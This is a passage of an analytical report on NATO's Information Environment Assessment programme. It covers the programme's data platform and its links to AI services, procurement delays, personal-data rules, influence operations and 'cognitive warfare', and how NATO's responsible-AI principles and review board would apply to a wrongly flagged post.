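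Osavul later announced that it had begun deploying its technology for NATO. It said it was providing AI tools for analysis and access to hard-to-reach public data. This is the clearest public sign that work has started, but it comes from a supplier and does not show how many analysts use the tools or how well they work.

### The platform's link to AI services

The data platform is meant to combine the data service's results with other material. Staff are to use it to request information from one another, assign tasks, label data, and write and distribute reports. It will also connect to the commercial data services that NATO buys.

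NCIA asked for "indicators and warnings" in both the data service and the platform. This may be duplication, or the platform may be meant to gather warnings from several suppliers. Either way, because the data service and the platform are separate, NATO could change its data supplier after 2028 without losing its own reports and labels.

On NATO's unclassified intranet, the platform is supposed to work with "NATO-accredited AI services" through two technical connections:

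- **An MCP server.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for giving language models access to data and tools. An AI assistant could use it to search earlier reports on the fishing rumour, for example, without an analyst having to paste them in.
- **An OpenAI-compatible API.** An API is an interface through which programs exchange requests and answers. This one would follow a format that OpenAI introduced and many other models now accept. NATO could therefore change models without rebuilding the platform, and the requirement does not mean that it has chosen OpenAI.

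NCIA has not said which models are accredited or what they will be allowed to do. If accreditation here means security approval, as it usually does for NATO's systems, an accredited model is cleared to handle NATO information but has not necessarily been shown to distinguish criticism from a hostile campaign.

The platform's AI services will be available only on the unclassified intranet. On NATO's classified network and the extranet shared with partners, people will be able to use the platform only to collaborate, request information, coordinate and distribute reports. Analysts who want to compare public posts with secret intelligence will have to do so without the platform's AI.

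### Awards and full capability

NCIA does not appear to have announced a winner for either the platform or the audience research by early December 2026. In June, NCIA's *Procurement Opportunities* still listed both, with awards planned for 30 November. The lack of news a few days after that date is weak evidence of a delay, because news about the data service also took a long time to appear. NCIA's list is also a poor guide to timing, since in June it still included equipment for testing military data links, for which NCIA had planned to award a contract in September 2025.

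NATO does not appear to have declared full operating capability either. NCIA's *Annual Report 2025*, published in July 2026, reports such milestones for several programmes, including the Maven Smart System, but does not mention IEA. NCIA took Maven, an AI system for military command, from funding approval to operational use in 18 months. That timeline is not fully comparable with IEA's, because the US military was already using Maven and NATO had less to design.

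NCIA expects the platform to take up to a year to install and connect. If full capability depends on the platform, NATO may not reach that milestone until late 2027, about five years after ACT's original target date. Meeting even the 2027 date would require the contract to have been awarded on time and ACT to have its 66 posts.

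## Responsible use: personal data, accountability and influence

NATO's main argument for IEA is that foreign states manipulate public debate in member countries and that this can threaten national security. Its 2024 policy mentions interference in democratic processes and institutions. *Cognitive warfare* (Deppe and Schaal, 2024) cites the European Union's diplomatic service, which detected almost 400 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2022. If NATO did not monitor public communication, it would notice such campaigns late, as its staff believe it did in Crimea.

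NATO also argues that it does not tell people what to think, and in its policy it promises to respect freedom of expression and "pluralism of opinion". NATO has no power to remove anyone's post, and most of the responses listed in the policy add information to the debate. Analysts, not the software, decide what a pattern means and what to report.

In 2022 Allied Command Transformation (ACT) told potential suppliers that the dark web was off limits for collection and that staff had to follow each social media site's rules. One written answer also excluded material behind usernames and passwords, but a later answer corrected this, saying that staff could use password-protected sites and that ACT excluded no data set "per se" except for reasons of policy, doctrine or law. ACT seems to have been thinking mainly of databases to which NATO subscribes.

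### Public posts can be personal data

B2 reported that Merlin involved "no personal collection". One of Merlin's designers joked that it was not Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

The assurance cannot be literally true under NATO's own definition of personal data. The *Personal Data Protection Framework Policy* (NATO, 2024) defines it as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual. This includes details that identify someone only when combined, and information people have made public is not exempt. If a fisherman posts under his own name that a NATO exercise has ruined the fishing, the post is both public and personal. Merlin could not have spotted several hundred Twitter accounts repeating a message without handling data about those accounts.

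The designer probably meant that Merlin did not build profiles of individuals. That distinction is reasonable, because a chart of how often people mention an exercise reveals nothing about any one of them. But the assurance covered a prototype, and NATO's later plans come closer to profiling. In 2023 NATO Allied Command Transformation wrote that IEA would identify "social groups and behaviours". The finished report may only describe groups, but the software has to sort individual accounts to find those groups. If it sorts accounts by their attitude to NATO or Russia, it is processing political beliefs, which are a special category of data under NATO's policy, alongside religion and health. Staff must then carry out a data protection impact assessment.

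They must also anonymise the data if the analysis still works without names, as topic clustering usually does. Network analysis requires a record of which account repeated which, although codes could replace the account names.

The policy's limit on the amount of data is harder to follow. NATO bodies may process only the minimum they need for a specific purpose and must delete personal data once that purpose is fulfilled. When a company asked in 2022 how much data IEA would take in, ACT answered "as much data as we can" and added that it might need some of it for years. That was before the policy, but early warning still favors collecting and keeping a lot of data, because analysts do not know in advance which posts will matter. NATO does not appear to have published a retention period for IEA.

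NCIA planned to use scraping as a fallback for the data service. Many platforms forbid scraping without permission, so this could break ACT's promise to follow the platforms' rules. The public notice does not limit scraping to sites that allow it, though the full contract may.

ACT also wanted to collect public information without revealing NATO's identity "wherever possible". This protects staff and keeps adversaries from learning what interests the Alliance. ACT described this discreet access as generally passive, so it is closer to reading public posts unnoticed than to joining a group under a false name. Still, NATO's data protection policy requires it to make clear to people why it is processing their data. A general notice on NATO's website could do that without revealing which accounts analysts follow.

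Audience research is less intrusive in this respect, because people who answer a survey know that they are taking part. However, NCIA's *Notification of Procurement Opportunity (NPO)* (2026) covers all member nations, so NATO will study the attitudes of its own citizens as well as the campaigns directed at them.

### What a citizen can do

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not bind NATO. As Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues explain, NATO's founding treaty and the agreements it signs govern the alliance, while its members remain bound by the laws they adopt. The Ottawa Agreement of 1951 protects NATO's archives and gives it immunity from legal proceedings unless it waives that immunity. A separate protocol protects the archives of its military headquarters. A national data protection authority therefore cannot enter NATO headquarters and inspect the IEA Unit's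 files on its own authority.

NATO's own policy partly fills this gap. The fisherman may ask a NATO body whether it holds data about him, see that data, correct mistakes in it and, in some circumstances, have it erased. He may also object if he suspects that NATO has no legitimate basis for using the data. NATO does not need his consent if the processing is necessary for its mandate or for a task in the public interest.

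If a NATO body refuses a person's request, its data protection officer tries to mediate. The officer must be impartial but may have other duties. The person can next complain to the head of that body or a delegate, and then appeal to a higher authority within NATO, whose decision is final. No independent court or regulator takes part.

The procedure is better than nothing, but it seems more useful to NATO's employees than to the public. The policy's examples of people with data rights are staff, their families, national delegates, visitors and users of NATO's web portals. A member of the public whose post NATO has collected would have to suspect this before using the procedure. NATO can also limit access if finding the data would take disproportionate resources.

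The policy's biggest gap is that it does not cover personal data processed for intelligence or counter-intelligence operations. IEA is not an intelligence service, but ACT expected to share some IEA data with open-source intelligence and cyber staff, and open-source researchers are to use the same data service. The policy could therefore cover the fisherman's post in one office but not in another.

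### The Dutch comparison

The Royal Netherlands Army set up its Land Information Manoeuvre Centre in March 2020 to analyse how the COVID-19 pandemic was affecting society. Its staff collected information from open sources, including information about groups that opposed the government's coronavirus measures. After the newspaper *NRC* reported on the centre in November 2020, the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, stopped its work. The ministry's data protection officer found that the centre had broken data protection law. An independent commission concluded in January 2023 that the centre had lacked a proper legal basis.

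The Dutch army started monitoring its own society without the mandate it needed to operate at home. IEA has a firmer basis because member governments endorsed the policy and fund the programme. NATO also directs IEA at communication about the Alliance rather than society in general. But the Dutch inquiries did not accept that information could be used freely just because it was public, and this applies to NATO's data too.

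The bigger difference is who could intervene. Dutch law applied to the army, and the minister had to answer to parliament. National parliaments can question their own ministers about IEA, but none controls NATO, which decides by consensus.

### From understanding to influence

StratCom exists to influence audiences as well as inform them, so IEA's findings are bound to be used for influence in some form. NATO distinguishes between IEA staff, who supply the understanding, and others, who decide how to use it. But the same analysis can support very different campaigns. Suppose analysts find that the fishing rumour mostly worries fathers who hope to pass on the family boat. NATO could use this finding to decide where to publish water tests under its own name. It could also use it to secretly pay local influencers to post touching pictures of fishing families with an allied warship in the background.

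At the StratCom Centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues worked through an invented campaign in which IEA had identified two "targets" before a military exercise in Latvia. One was Russian-speaking sports enthusiasts aged 18 to 25 in large EU cities, who liked Russian rap and fast cars and hated NATO. The other was Latvian-speaking men aged 35 to 50 near the borders with Russia and Belarus, who distrusted vaccines and blamed NATO for the war in Ukraine.

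The researchers prompted GPT-4 to play both audiences and help design the campaign. Its output included a warning that a show of force might confirm the audiences' beliefs. Its suggestions were to explain the exercise openly, use rap or sport to reach the younger group, and recruit influencers to spread "positive or neutral narratives". Its proposals for the older men were the slogan "NATO: Protecting Homes, Preserving Traditions" and a picture of a father and child flying a kite, with the shadows of NATO soldiers on the horizon.

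The researchers found the results generic and perhaps not directly usable. The exercise shows that specialists close to NATO saw IEA as a way to choose and persuade audiences inside the EU. It is not evidence that NATO runs such campaigns, because both audiences were hypothetical and the centre does not set NATO's policy. Elsewhere, the researchers listed medical records among the data that AI could analyse to understand an audience, but said that this was hypothetical and that the centre did not do it.

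NATO's rules for psychological operations offer some protection. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe these operations as based on true information attributable to NATO or to a cooperating country or organisation. Secretly paying influencers would be hard to reconcile with that. But a truthful message can still exploit someone's fears. The researchers called persuasion based on personality profiles "manipulation", and they doubted that it worked as well as its supporters believe, because people's circumstances also affect their behaviour.

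ACT blurred the line in its 2023 article, which said that IEA offers the ability to deliver tailored communication to "report, command, inform, persuade, confuse, coerce, distract or deceive". Read literally, this means that NATO was building a tool for deception. The context suggests that the sentence was meant to describe the information environment and was badly written. The sentence begins with easy access to technology, and the next one is about what "anyone, on any level" can do. The functions that NCIA set out to buy also involve collecting and analysing communication, not sending it. However, ACT went on to mention "opportunities to exploit vulnerabilities" without specifying whose.

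### The argument over "cognitive warfare"

ACT has also been developing a concept of cognitive warfare, and some of the same language appears in its writing on IEA. In an exploratory version, it defined cognitive warfare as activities that influence, protect or disrupt how people think to gain an advantage over an adversary. Deppe and Schaal, political scientists at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, assessed this version against eight criteria for a good concept. They found it internally coherent but hard to tell apart from "hybrid warfare". They also found it hard to measure because it covered a long list of tactics, many of them covert or dependent on future technology. They worried that the public might misunderstand the word "warfare" and that adversaries could use it in disinformation.

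In its summary of the concept, ACT described growing support for populism as a possible sign that hostile "cognitive attacks" had succeeded. It may sometimes be one, but voters also have their own reasons for disliking a government. An IEA analyst who starts from ACT's suggestion could easily mistake a domestic political movement for the result of a foreign campaign. ACT recognised that NATO's military has no direct mandate to deal with such vulnerabilities in society.

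Nilsson, Haga and Hellström (2026), in *Definitional ambiguity in cognitive warfare*, reviewed 52 publications on the subject for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. They found that the publications made broad assumptions, had limited scientific rigour and added little to older work on propaganda. They argued that if every form of influence counts as warfare, the term loses its legal and analytical meaning.

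One good reply is that the concept's main purpose, according to Deppe and Schaal, is defensive: to make NATO's decision-making more resilient. ACT's definition is broader, however, since it includes disrupting other people's thinking. Another good reply is that armed forces judge a concept by whether it helps them prepare, as Nilsson and colleagues accept, so a vague one can still be useful for drawing attention and resources to a neglected threat. The second reply works better for planning than for monitoring, because an analyst who has to decide whether a fisherman belongs to a hostile campaign needs a precise definition. NATO's 2024 definition of an information threat is considerably more precise than "cognitive warfare".

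Neither study examines IEA. The programme itself appears to have no prominent public critics, perhaps because few people outside NATO and its suppliers have heard of it.

### A wrongly flagged post

If the software flags the fisherman's post as part of a hostile campaign when he has only had a bad week at sea, NATO's six principles of responsible AI use ought to help him. NATO published their full wording in 2021. It released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, but Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that only a summary was public at the time. The summary kept all six principles by name but did not repeat their wording. The NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund backed by member countries, still included them in its responsible investment strategy (NIF, 2026).

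**Lawfulness** requires AI applications to comply with national and international law, including human rights law, "as applicable". That qualifier matters because much of the law that protects the fisherman from his own government does not bind NATO. He would have to rely mainly on NATO's internal data protection policy.

The principle of **responsibility and accountability** requires "clear human responsibility". A named analyst should therefore decide whether a flagged post is hostile. An analyst who approves hundreds of flags an hour without reading them is not exercising that responsibility.

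**Explainability and traceability** mean that staff should be able to find out why the software flagged the post, for example because it resembled messages from forty fake accounts. They would need a record of the model's version, the evidence and the analyst's decision. Commercial secrecy could make this difficult. ACT told companies in 2022 that some details of Brandwatch and of the Merlin prototype were proprietary.

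**Reliability** requires NATO to define what each application is for and test it for that use. A detector that works on Russian state media may fail on posts by angry fishermen. It may also be accurate enough to suggest which posts to read first but not to measure a campaign's size.

**Governability** requires staff to be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. In the fisherman's case, they would also have to correct every copy of the label, which becomes difficult once someone has put it in a report or passed it to intelligence staff.

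**Bias mitigation** requires "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias. NATO could compare how often the detector wrongly flags Russian-speaking and Latvian-speaking fishermen. Its 2021 strategy mentions gender, ethnicity and "personal attributes" but not political opinion, the most obvious source of bias in this kind of work.

### Who checks

NATO (2022) established a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, business, universities or civil society. According to NATO, the board develops toolkits and a certification standard, while AI project leaders periodically assess their own compliance. Self-assessment can catch problems early because the project team knows the system best, but it is a weak check on a team that wants its project to succeed.

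The board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI. NATO's public description of the board includes no power to hear the fisherman's complaint or stop a system. The planned certificate is a "process standard", so it would presumably show that a team had followed the right steps, not that its detector made few mistakes.

The principles do not bind suppliers directly. In its revised strategy, NATO wants to "encourage" companies to follow them, so any firm obligation would have to come from the contract. NCIA's public notice for the data service mentions neither the principles nor data protection, but the contract may cover both. Under its data protection policy, NATO must also agree specific terms with any company that processes personal data for it. Companies that operate in the EU generally have to follow the GDPR themselves, so the fisherman might also be able to complain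 to a regulator about the supplier.

The EU's AI Act is unlikely to help him. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues examined a draft from June 2023, which excluded AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The law adopted in 2024 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. NATO's civilian communicators could therefore probably rely on the exclusion too, even if the Act bound NATO. A supplier that sells the same product to ordinary businesses must still comply with the Act for those customers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommended that military users follow the EU's voluntary ethics guidelines anyway, including those on human oversight and privacy.

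In 2021 NATO promised to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. It did not promise to publish them, and no assessment of IEA appears to be public. NATO could release a summary with the system's error rates, retention periods and safeguards for political opinions, without revealing which accounts it monitors.
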